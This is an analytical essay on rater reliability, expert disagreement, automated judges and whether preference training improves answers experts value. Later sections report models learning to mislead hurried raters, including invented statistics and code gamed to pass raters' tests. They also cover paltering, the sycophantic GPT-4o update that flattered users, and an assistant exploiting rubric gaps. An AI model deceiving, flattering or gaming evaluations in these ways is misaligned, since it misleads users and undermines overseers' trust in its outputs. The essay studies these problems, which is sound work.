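Researchers can use the intraclass correlation as a measure of reliability. Random errors spread out each set of scores without giving the two sets anything more in common, so what they share becomes a smaller part of the whole. If the physician's reliability is 0.6 and the patient's 0.3, and physicians and patients agree perfectly underneath, we should expect:

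1 × √(0.6 × 0.3) = √0.18 ≈ 0.42

So the apparent difference of opinion could be nothing but noise. Averaging over several raters cancels out some of the noise. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r). With the same physician and more patients, the expected correlation rises:

| Patients averaged | Reliability of the patients' average | Expected correlation with one physician |
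|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Two studies of the same people could therefore report very different correlations just because one recruited more raters per answer.

Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. If the physician's and the single patient's ratings had a correlation of 0.30, dividing by 0.42 would give a true correlation of about 0.71, so noise would explain much of their disagreement but not all of it. This correction needs good estimates of both reliabilities, and it assumes that the errors are random, which they aren't if every patient misses the same false claim.

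In the study of emotional support, individual lay raters had a reliability of only 0.08 when judging whether an answer endorsed a harmful view. If we treat the trained raters' agreement of 0.40 as their reliability, the ratings of one lay rater and one trained rater who applied identical standards would have a correlation of only 0.18. The American law professors agreed with each other little more often than chance on most kinds of question, so we shouldn't expect lay people to match any one professor closely.

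### How often physicians disagree

HealthBench provides the largest set of expert gradings discussed here. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 gradings in which 186 physicians decided whether an answer met one of 34 general criteria. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. They disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 pairs of answer and criterion.

If two physicians had each marked 77% of cases as met at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. The actual rate of 22.5% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36, which is well above chance but far below what a shared standard would produce. The rate varied only moderately with the subject. Physicians disagreed on 30% of cases about whether an answer asked for missing context, 19% of those about expressing uncertainty, and 26% of those about emergency referrals, where one might hope for near unanimity.

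Borgohain and Mariathas then used a statistical model to find the sources of the variation in grades. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of it, so physicians didn't disagree mainly because some were stricter than others. Removing the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual grading habits lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. The criterion being graded explained 15.8% of the variation in grades, because answers meet some criteria more often than others, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

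That leaves 81.8% of the variation in grades unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret this remainder as disagreement about particular cases, but it must also include differences between the answers, because their model has no term for which answer was graded. Suppose one answer tells a person with chest pain to call an ambulance and another tells them to rest. Two physicians would presumably agree that only the first meets a criterion about emergency referrals, but the difference between the two answers' grades would still add to the 81.8%.

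The disagreement rate gives a rough idea of how much of the remainder is really disagreement. For yes-or-no grades, the variance within cases is half the rate at which two graders disagree. That rate was about 22%, so the variance within cases was about 0.11, compared with 0.18 for all the grades. Disagreement therefore accounts for about 61% of the variation, including the 2.4% due to some physicians being more generous than others:

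| Source of the variation in grades | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Some criteria are easier to meet | 16% |
| Some physicians are more generous | 2% |
| Some answers are better, and physicians agree about it | 23% |
| Physicians disagree about a particular answer | 59% |

The first two figures come directly from the study. The other two are estimates, but they suggest that about a quarter of the "unexplained" variation is agreement.

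### What two graders can't show

Physicians could disagree for at least two reasons. One physician may consistently think that "see a doctor soon" is an adequate warning, while another wants the word "emergency". Or a physician may have missed a sentence and would give a different grade on another day. To tell these apart, researchers would have to have the same physician grade the same case twice, and nobody did so for HealthBench.

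Evidence from pathology shows that the second cause can be important. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. When a pathologist had first diagnosed atypia (abnormal cells that aren't cancer), the second diagnosis matched only 53% of the time. Based on this, Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that such inconsistency could account for 20% to 40% of the variation their model left unexplained. But this is a guess, since checking a written answer against a criterion may be easier or harder than classifying borderline cells.

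A further limitation is that 94% of cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements are ties. Even if 90% of all physicians would say an answer meets a criterion, two chosen at random would split on it 18% of the time, compared with 50% if physicians were evenly divided. A single tie therefore doesn't show whether one grader holds an unusual view or the profession is divided.

The study also can't show whether specialists agree more when grading in their own field. Physicians who were apparently doing so disagreed about as much as the others, but the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person graded, so a real effect would have been hard to detect.

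### Missing information and medical uncertainty

Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether physicians disagree most when medicine itself has no clear answer. They used labels that other physicians had given some of HealthBench's conversations. These labels distinguished conversations that were ambiguously worded or lacked information someone could have supplied from those that involved only medical uncertainty.

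| Kind of conversation | Cases | Share on which physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Conversations with missing information or ambiguous wording had 2.55 times the odds of disagreement of conversations with no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.01), although the confidence interval of 0.82 to 1.25 doesn't rule out a modest one.

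This makes sense if physicians can agree that the evidence is unclear and that a good answer should say so. But when a question leaves out information, physicians with the same medical knowledge can still disagree about how the assistant should respond. Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets but doesn't name the tablets. One physician might give credit for sound general advice, while another might expect the assistant to ask which tablets they are.

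Rubric authors could reduce such disagreement by adding the missing details or by stating what an answer should do without them. But the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, because physicians still agreed on 72% of cases with missing information, and the labels don't show which of the other cases physicians would disagree on. The comparison also doesn't appear to adjust for the criterion, so some of the difference could arise because physicians applied vaguer criteria to the conversations with missing information.

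### Is disagreement an error?

Researchers often combine several experts' verdicts into one and treat disagreement as noise. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a body of work that rejects this practice. Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement can reveal unclear content, vague instructions or real differences between raters. Others recommend publishing every verdict, so that readers can tell whether a model made a plain mistake or agreed with a minority of physicians.

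In the German forum study, a majority vote would have discarded 15 of the 16 warnings about potential harm, because only one specialist in three had objected in those cases. Some of those objections may have been mistaken, but others may have come from the only specialist who knew about a particular risk. A developer trying to prevent harm should have someone read all 16 replies again.

But disagreement isn't always informative, because a physician may have made a mistake, such as misreading a dose. Asking both graders to explain their verdicts would often show whether this had happened, since a grader who had made a mistake would probably withdraw the verdict, while one with a considered objection would stand by it. HealthBench's yes-or-no grades don't include explanations.

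Disagreement among experts also limits how often an automated judge can agree with them. If two physicians split on a case, the judge can match only one of them. If they disagree on 22% of cases, even a judge that matched them on every case where they agreed would match a randomly chosen physician only 89% of the time (78% plus half of 22%). We should therefore compare the judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other, not to 100%.

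By that standard, some automated judges of medical answers do well. Borgohain and Mariathas report that in Stanford's MedHELM project, a panel of language models agreed with clinicians slightly more closely (an intraclass correlation of 0.47) than clinicians agreed with each other (0.43). They suspect this reflects the models' greater consistency rather than better judgment. Both correlations are low enough that the panel and the clinicians could often disagree about a particular answer.

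### Whose standard do automated judges apply?

An automated judge that only partly agrees with experts may be applying their standard imperfectly, or applying someone else's standard well. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) tries to find out which. The researchers wrote 25 requests for dietary advice and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. Ten dietitians and ten lay users chose the better answer to each dietary request, and ten clinical psychologists and ten lay users did the same for mental health. GPT-4 was the automated judge, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to judge as an expert in the field.

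| Agreement with the automated judge | Ordinary instructions | Instructed to act as an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 64% | 68% |
| Psychologists | 60% | 64% |
| Lay users, dietary advice | 80% | 76% |
| Lay users, mental health | 80% | 76% |

The judge agreed with the experts only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance, and less often than the experts agreed with each other. Telling the judge to act as an expert made it agree slightly more with the experts and slightly less with the lay users.

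The evidence is weaker than it looks because the samples were probably small. All these percentages are multiples of 4%, which suggests that each is a number of matches out of 25. If so, the judge matched the dietitians on 16 requests and the lay users on 20, and the expert instructions changed one verdict per comparison. The paper gives a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference between experts and lay users in each field, but 25 requests can't produce so small a value. Across both fields, the judge matched the experts on 31 of 50 requests and the lay users on 40. This difference could be real, but a larger study is needed to confirm it.

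We also don't know how often each group chose GPT-4o's answers. If the judge and the lay users had each picked GPT-4o 90% of the time, they would have agreed on 82% of requests by chance alone.

The explanations help show what the judge missed. Dietitians and psychologists objected to inaccurate or harmful advice, such as an answer that used a few vague symptoms to tell someone which condition they probably had. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and repeated details from the answer as reasons to like it. It also tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one. One psychologist preferred a short description of symptoms because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and too much information could cause needless worry.

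The researchers suspect that GPT-4 resembled lay users because its preference training relied largely on lay ratings. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. GPT-4 might also resemble lay users because visible qualities are easier for both to judge than qualities that take expertise to check, regardless of how GPT-4 was trained.

A much broader 2025 study by Bavaresco and colleagues, which tested 11 language models on 20 kinds of judgment, found the same pattern. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) report in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* that the models' judgments in that study correlated more closely with those of non-experts than with those of experts. Because the study covered 20 tasks, the result is unlikely to be due to one unusual set of questions. But researchers may give experts harder tasks, on which experts also agree less with each other.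 That disagreement would make the expert ratings noisier and lower the models' correlation with them, even if the models had no bias toward lay judgments.

Almaghout and colleagues compared four newer models with professional translators who marked errors in the same translations. They measured overlap with a score from 0 to 1 that rises when two raters mark the same passages and falls when either marks something the other doesn't. On major errors, the translators scored 0.45 with each other, and the models scored 0.31 to 0.43 with the translators. On minor errors, the translators scored 0.33 and the models only 0.12 to 0.17. So the best models agreed with the translators almost as well as the translators agreed with each other on major errors, but all the models did much worse on minor ones. Agreement on minor errors matters more as translations improve, because the remaining differences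 between good systems are increasingly minor.

### A favourable result from Swiss law exams

Lawyers have tested automated judges in several countries, with very different results. The most favourable result comes from *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a test based on 340 law exams from the University of Zurich. Law professors wrote model answers to its long questions, and an automated judge compares each AI answer with the professor's.

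To check the judge, three people with Swiss master's degrees in law, all of whom had a doctorate or were working on one, scored the same 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 and differed by 1.95 points on average. Weighted kappa was lower, at 0.49, partly because kappa, unlike correlation, falls when one expert is consistently stricter than another.

Fan and colleagues then left out each expert in turn and checked, for every answer, whether the judge's score or the omitted expert's was closer to the average of the other two. The judge's score was closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers in the three comparisons.

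This is good evidence that the judge's score can replace that of a single expert, but the test rewards scores near the middle as well as good judgment. Suppose three experts give an answer 3, 6 and 9 points, and the judge gives it 6. When the first expert is left out, the other two average 7.5, so the judge is 1.5 points away and the expert 4.5. The judge beats the third expert by the same margin and ties with the second. A judge could get this result without any legal knowledge, just by avoiding extreme scores. Almaghout and colleagues note that the test's inventors found it unreliable when people agree too little with each other. The Swiss experts agreed fairly well overall, but the automated judges differed most from them on answers that the experts also disagreed about.

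Besides the professors' answers, the judge was given instructions that two legally trained authors had refined in a pilot study, including penalties for false citations. Three models scored each answer, and only the lowest score counted. This made the judge stricter, because a mistake could lower the score even if only one model detected it.

### Polish and Bengali legal answers

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had much less success with GPT-4o as the only judge. Three models took the exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment. The official committee graded the drafts, and GPT-4o also graded them, using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

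| Model | Committee, total out of 100 | GPT-4o, total out of 100 | Committee, use of law out of 30 | GPT-4o, use of law out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik, a Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

A candidate needed 50 points to pass, so GPT-4o would have passed all three models and the committee none. The committee found that the drafts cited provisions that don't exist and real ones that didn't apply. For language and style, worth 10 points, the committee gave GPT-4.1 and Claude 7 each, and GPT-4o gave them 8 each. GPT-4o's grades were therefore closest to the experts' on qualities that are easy to see. Even the committee members at first thought some drafts looked like proper judgments.

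The committee graded only three drafts, and it knew that models had written them. Prejudice could have lowered its grades, but it can't explain the false citations. The gap may be unusually large because the judge was GPT-4o, which Fan and colleagues found to be the most lenient of four models they compared as judges.

A Bengali study shows that an automated judge can also be stricter than lawyers. Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context*, took real questions from a Bangladeshi Facebook group for legal help and had four models answer them. Three lawyers and Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded the answers to 50 difficult questions out of 5:

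| Model | Lawyers | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4.25 | 3.61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.96 | 3.77 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.38 | 3.18 |

The lawyers and the judge chose the same top two and bottom two models. The judge ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first, but its preference was too small to be statistically significant. The lawyers ranked GPT-4.1 Mini first, and their preference was significant in a question-by-question comparison of the two models (p = 0.001), but not after the researchers adjusted for having compared all four (p = 0.15). This disagreement is much milder than the one in Poland.

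The lawyers and the automated judge differed most on completeness. The lawyers gave GPT-4.1 Mini an average of 4.33 for completeness, while the judge gave it 2.94. Both gave it about 4.5 for clarity. The models were told to answer in five sentences or fewer, so the lawyers may have excused omissions that the judge penalized. Aftahee and colleagues describe agreement among the lawyers as substantial but don't report a figure, so we can't tell whether a fourth lawyer would have been closer to the other three than the judge was.

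### Ranking models and trusting answers

An automated judge can rank models correctly even if all its grades are wrong. The Polish committee failed all three models. If GPT-4o had added 50 points to each of the committee's grades, it would have ranked the models in the same order but passed them all.

The best recent evidence for automated judges comes from ranking models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (October 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions and ranked the models by an automated measure of how correct their written answers were. An automated judge with a rubric and human experts who didn't know which model had written each answer both produced nearly the same ranking, with rank correlations above 0.88.

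That is a strong result for anyone who wants to know which model is better at Colombian law. But it is easier to achieve than agreement on single answers, because each model's score averages over many answers and random errors largely cancel out. The models also differed widely in ability. The best got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right and the worst 57.7%, so a judge doesn't have to be very precise to tell them apart.

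The Colombian judge was stricter than the Polish one. It marked only about half of the legal rules the models cited as correct, and the rest were either the wrong rule or didn't exist. Manrique and colleagues also found that models whose answers seemed more relevant to the question tended to be less correct (a rank correlation of −0.46). A judge that scored answers mainly on relevance could therefore have ranked the models in roughly the wrong order.

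Developers who want to use an automated judge for a new subject can't assume that it will behave like the Colombian one. They need several experts to grade the same sample of answers, ideally grading some of them twice, to find out how consistent the experts are before attributing disagreements to errors by the judge. The sample should also include fluent answers with serious errors, like the Polish drafts. Using the judge to grade thousands more answers reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a systematic error such as missing false citations.

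## Does training on approval improve what experts value?

An error that most raters miss does more damage in preference training than on a leaderboard, because the assistant learns to produce more answers like the one people liked. But people also like answers for good reasons, so training on approval could just as well improve the things experts value. The outcome should depend on how often raters notice errors.

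### A simple model of approval

Suppose an assistant can answer a question in two ways. In this invented example, raters give a plain, correct answer 2 points. A polished answer is worth 3, but it contains an error, and raters who notice the error take off 3 points. The polished answer's average rating is therefore:

average rating = 3 − 3 × share of raters who notice the error

This is higher than 2 whenever fewer than a third of raters notice the error. If the raters compare the answers in pairs instead, those who miss the error prefer the polished answer and those who notice it prefer the plain one:

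| Share who notice the error | Average rating of the polished answer | Share who prefer it to the plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 100% |
| 20% | 2.4 | 80% |
| 33% | 2.0 | 67% |
| 40% | 1.8 | 60% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 20% |

When 40% of raters notice the error, the plain answer has the higher average rating, but most raters still prefer the polished one. In pairwise comparisons, a rater who spotted a serious mistake has no more influence than one who slightly preferred the wording, so the polished answer keeps its advantage until half of the raters notice the error.

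An expert who always noticed the error would give the polished answer 0. If 20% of lay raters noticed it, switching from plain to polished answers would raise an assistant's lay rating from 2 to 2.4 and lower its expert rating from 2 to 0.

Training doesn't have to end that way, because everyone would rate a polished answer without the error 3. If 20% of raters notice the error, correcting it raises the average rating by 0.6 points, while polishing a plain answer without adding an error raises it by 1. Approval still rewards accuracy, but less than it rewards polish. What the assistant learns will also depend on whether accuracy or polish is easier for it to change.

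If approval works roughly this way, it should track quality only where raters can check an answer. The errors that remain after training should also be harder to notice than those before it, since training removes the ones raters catch.

### Training for hurried raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the same small models before and after preference training. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

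The researchers ran the reading task with two reward models, one trained on votes from Arena and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments.

| | Reading, Arena votes | Reading, similar arguments | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong answers that raters approved, before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved, after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |
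| Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong, after | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training, but raters approved of them more often. In one version of the reading task, raters ended up doing worse than chance. They weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on answers from both before and after the model's training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

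The trained models' mistakes were also harder to spot. In one reading question, the model invented economic statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access journals, and a rater cited those statistics as a reason to agree. In one programming problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's. But the trained model's program passed every test the raters wrote, while the original model's failed the first.

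Lack of time limited these raters more than lack of knowledge did. Anyone who reads English well could have answered the reading questions with enough time, and the programmers had relevant training.

However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts serious doubt on what the experiment shows. They reviewed the code and found what they call "major bugs". In the reading task, the reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward arguments for sounding plausible but could not check them. In about 86% to 88% of examples, the assistant was given too little of the passage to work out the answer. When the critics corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

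Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. A reward model that isn't given the passage is like a rater who never notices the error. This is an extreme case, so the reading results show how such incentives can work but probably exaggerate their strength in ordinary training. Correctness also had little chance to improve.

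The programming task didn't have these two faults, but it rewarded programs for passing the two easiest official tests, not for winning anyone's approval. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because it matched the students' verdicts almost as well as the students matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). Models they trained on correctness itself became more accurate and misled raters far less often, which suggests that the choice of reward mattered more than the training method.

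### Errors behind a confident style

Even without preference training, a model can win much more approval than its knowledge warrants. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models to copy ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

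On tests of factual knowledge, exam questions and programming, the imitation models did no better than the models they were built from, and sometimes did worse. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, ChatGPT and an imitation model both wrote an introduction, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation model's was entirely wrong, but a crowd worker who didn't know the subject would have had little reason to prefer either.

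The tests used different questions from the ones crowd workers saw, so they don't show how many errors the workers missed. The imitation models also stayed on task, which matters to users, while the original models often failed to follow instructions. The crowd's ratings levelled off when Gudibande and colleagues added more of ChatGPT's answers to the training data, which brought no gain on the tests. The ratings rose with larger underlying models, which also did better on the tests. Crowd workers overestimated how close the imitation models were to ChatGPT, but had some sense of which were better.

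Imitation could also improve the substance of answers when the examples covered the subject. A model trained on 6,000 examples of one type of factual question soon approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that type.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how much a confident tone hides errors from crowd workers. They instructed models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and the workers marked the errors in the answers, which included summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The three researchers then carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. They called their verdicts "expert", but they weren't specialists in the answers' subjects, and they knew what the experiment was testing.

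Crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. Crowd workers found more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers probably were more accurate, since they tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.

Other crowd workers rated the answers' overall quality, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. Assertiveness may have raised the ratings, or better answers may also have sounded more assertive. In another part of the study, refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. A separate group had marked the errors, so the people who gave the overall ratings may have missed them, or may have noticed them and not minded.

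If preference training rewards assertiveness, models trained this way should be more assertive than other models whose answers people like equally well. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than other models whose answers were liked as much. They call the evidence preliminary, and Llama 2 differed from the other models in many ways besides its preference training.

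A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), reports that preference training increased both satisfaction and misleading language. After training, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating, an increase of 48%. In the same test, the model made more unverified claims and more often "paltered", meaning that it misled people with literally true statements. Both became more common on political questions too, though only by about 4%. If language models gave the ratings, as they often do in place of people in such experiments, the result shows what automated judges reward and not necessarily what people like.

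A limited search found no repeat of Wen and colleagues' experiment with the leading assistants of 2026. These assistants' answers contain fewer obvious errors than those of a small 2023 model, so the remaining errors may be too rare to matter much, or they may be harder to catch.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described in unusual detail a case in which user approval misled it. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

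For this update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It had also changed other things, including how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that the reward based on clicks had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

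Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

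This fits the idea that people can approve of an answer without seeing its flaws. Like the lay raters in the emotional-support study, users of the new GPT-4o may have found excessive agreement hard to recognise in a single reply. The harm may also have appeared only after many replies. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

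The episode is weaker evidence about domain experts. The testers were specialists in how models should behave, not psychologists or physicians. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so the episode can't show how much the clicks contributed. The company still considers user feedback useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it has committed to blocking a release over concerns about behaviour even when users respond well in a trial.

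### Why comparing products isn't enough

Many experts like preference-trained assistants. American law professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues' about three-quarters of the time, and several models outscored physicians on HealthBench Professional. Length and formatting don't seem to explain all of this preference, judging by Wu and colleagues' results from MedArena.

These results make it unlikely that preference training ruins answers for experts, but they don't show that it improves them, because a new assistant usually also has a different underlying model and training data, and often different tools. GPT-3 and GPT-4, for example, differed in far more than their preference training.

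Suppose a better underlying model raised experts' ratings by 10 points and preference training lowered them by 2. The new product would still score 8 points higher than the old one, and someone comparing the two might credit preference training with the improvement, even though it made the improvement smaller.

Isolating the effect would require blinded experts to judge the same model's answers to the same questions before and after preference training. A limited search found no study that did this for a general-purpose assistant trained on lay people's approval. But two recent studies had experts compare a model with a version of it that had received a different kind of training, based on rubrics.

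### Training on rubrics

In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to conduct medical consultations with simulated patients. A language model played the patients, some of whom withheld important details unless the assistant asked for them directly. One patient with swollen lips said only that she took a blood pressure pill. The assistant had to ask for its name to learn that it was lisinopril, which can cause this kind of swelling.

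After each consultation, Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the assistant against a rubric. A perfect consultation earned 3 points. The plan for managing the patient's condition counted for a third of the score and the diagnosis for two-ninths. History-taking, communication, documentation and style each counted for a ninth. The assistant lost 2 points for inventing clinical information and 3 for recommending something unsafe for that patient, such as opioids for someone hiding an addiction.

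The grader had the correct diagnosis and the details the patient was withholding, so this was very different from training on approval. In the invented example, training rewarded an error because few raters noticed it. A grader that has the correct answer should detect far more errors, though it can still make mistakes.

Board-certified physicians then compared the original and trained models in 97 cases that other clinicians had designed, without knowing which model was which:

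| | Preferred the trained model | No preference | Preferred the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | 87.6% | 2.1% | 10.3% |
| Safety of the management plan | 42.3% | 54.6% | 3.1% |
| Natural conversation | 47.4% | 49.5% | 3.1% |
| Empathy and tone | 29.9% | 61.9% | 8.2% |

They also preferred the trained model's information gathering in 90.7% of cases, its management plans in 75.3% and its diagnoses in 66.0%. They saw no significant difference in how often the two models made things up. This is the best evidence here that training can improve what experts value, since the underlying model stayed the same and these physicians did not grade it during training.

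The trained model was preferred almost nine to one, but its gains in accuracy were much smaller. On two outside tests of diagnosis, its accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.6% and from 53.5% to 60.0%, and neither gain was statistically significant. Physicians may reasonably prefer a consultation with better questions even when both models reach the same diagnosis.

The assistant could also exploit weaknesses in the rubric. When the rubric had no penalty for long conversations, the assistant worked through exhaustive lists of symptoms instead of following up the most likely explanations. According to the automated grader, it missed warning signs in 45.5% of deliberately difficult consultations before training and still missed them in 31.5% afterward. All the patients were simulated, and Google's own researchers ran the study.

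The gain was smaller for research plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's in 70% of their judgments. They gave the original plans an average of 7.31 out of 10 and the new ones 7.89. They noted that the new plans often included more rigorous evaluations, while the original plans were simpler but often vague. These ratings don't show whether the new plans would lead to better research.

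Experts can also improve the rubrics used in this kind of training. For *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians corrected rubrics that GPT-5.1 had drafted for real medical questions, so that developers could use them to train other models.

### Training on experts' preferences

Experts could replace lay raters and say which answers they prefer, instead of writing rubrics. Their judgments contain information that ordinary reward models lack. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes reward models trained on scientists' ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability. In 62% to 69% of new pairs, the biology and social-science versions correctly predicted which item a scientist had rated higher. The best general-purpose reward model did so in 49% to 55%, which is about as good as guessing. But nobody used these reward models to train an assistant that scientists then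 judged.

Training on experts' preferences could also leave serious problems in place. For Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, more than 736 clinicians made 26,804 blinded comparisons of AI answers. They also rated the answers from −2 to +2 for harmlessness and accuracy, with negative ratings for clinically important problems. The figures for some of the models were:

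| Model | Preference score | Negative ratings for harmlessness | Negative ratings for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

If the preference scores use the same scale as InstructGPT's reward model, clinicians would be expected to prefer GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, to Llama 3.3 about 79% of the time. Yet GPT-OSS got negative ratings for harmlessness more than twice as often. Across all 12 models with published figures, preference scores and negative harmlessness ratings have a correlation of about −0.06, so the preferred models were hardly any safer. (Elhassan and colleagues report −0.61, which these figures don't reproduce.)

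But the models didn't answer the same mix of questions. Some had to interpret images of heart tracings, on which all the tested models did badly, and this may have lowered GPT-4o's accuracy ratings. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to which model is safest.

The individual votes avoid this problem, because each clinician rated both of the answers they chose between. Features that Elhassan and colleagues call "surface-level" explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than harmlessness and accuracy did. These features included length and clarity, but also completeness, which is part of the substance of a medical answer. Elhassan and colleagues also count a vote as uninformative about safety if the clinician gave both answers the same safety rating. But when two answers are equally safe, it makes sense to choose between them for another reason.

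The more worrying votes are those in which a clinician preferred the answer they had rated as less safe. Elhassan and colleagues suggest reversing a vote when the clinician rated the losing answer higher for harmlessness or accuracy. Developers could also train reward models on the corrected votes. This might sometimes overcorrect, because an answer rated +1 for harmlessness would lose to one rated +2 even if both were safe and the first was much more useful. Reversing these votes would stop training from rewarding errors that clinicians noticed but voted for anyway, though it wouldn't correct for errors they missed.
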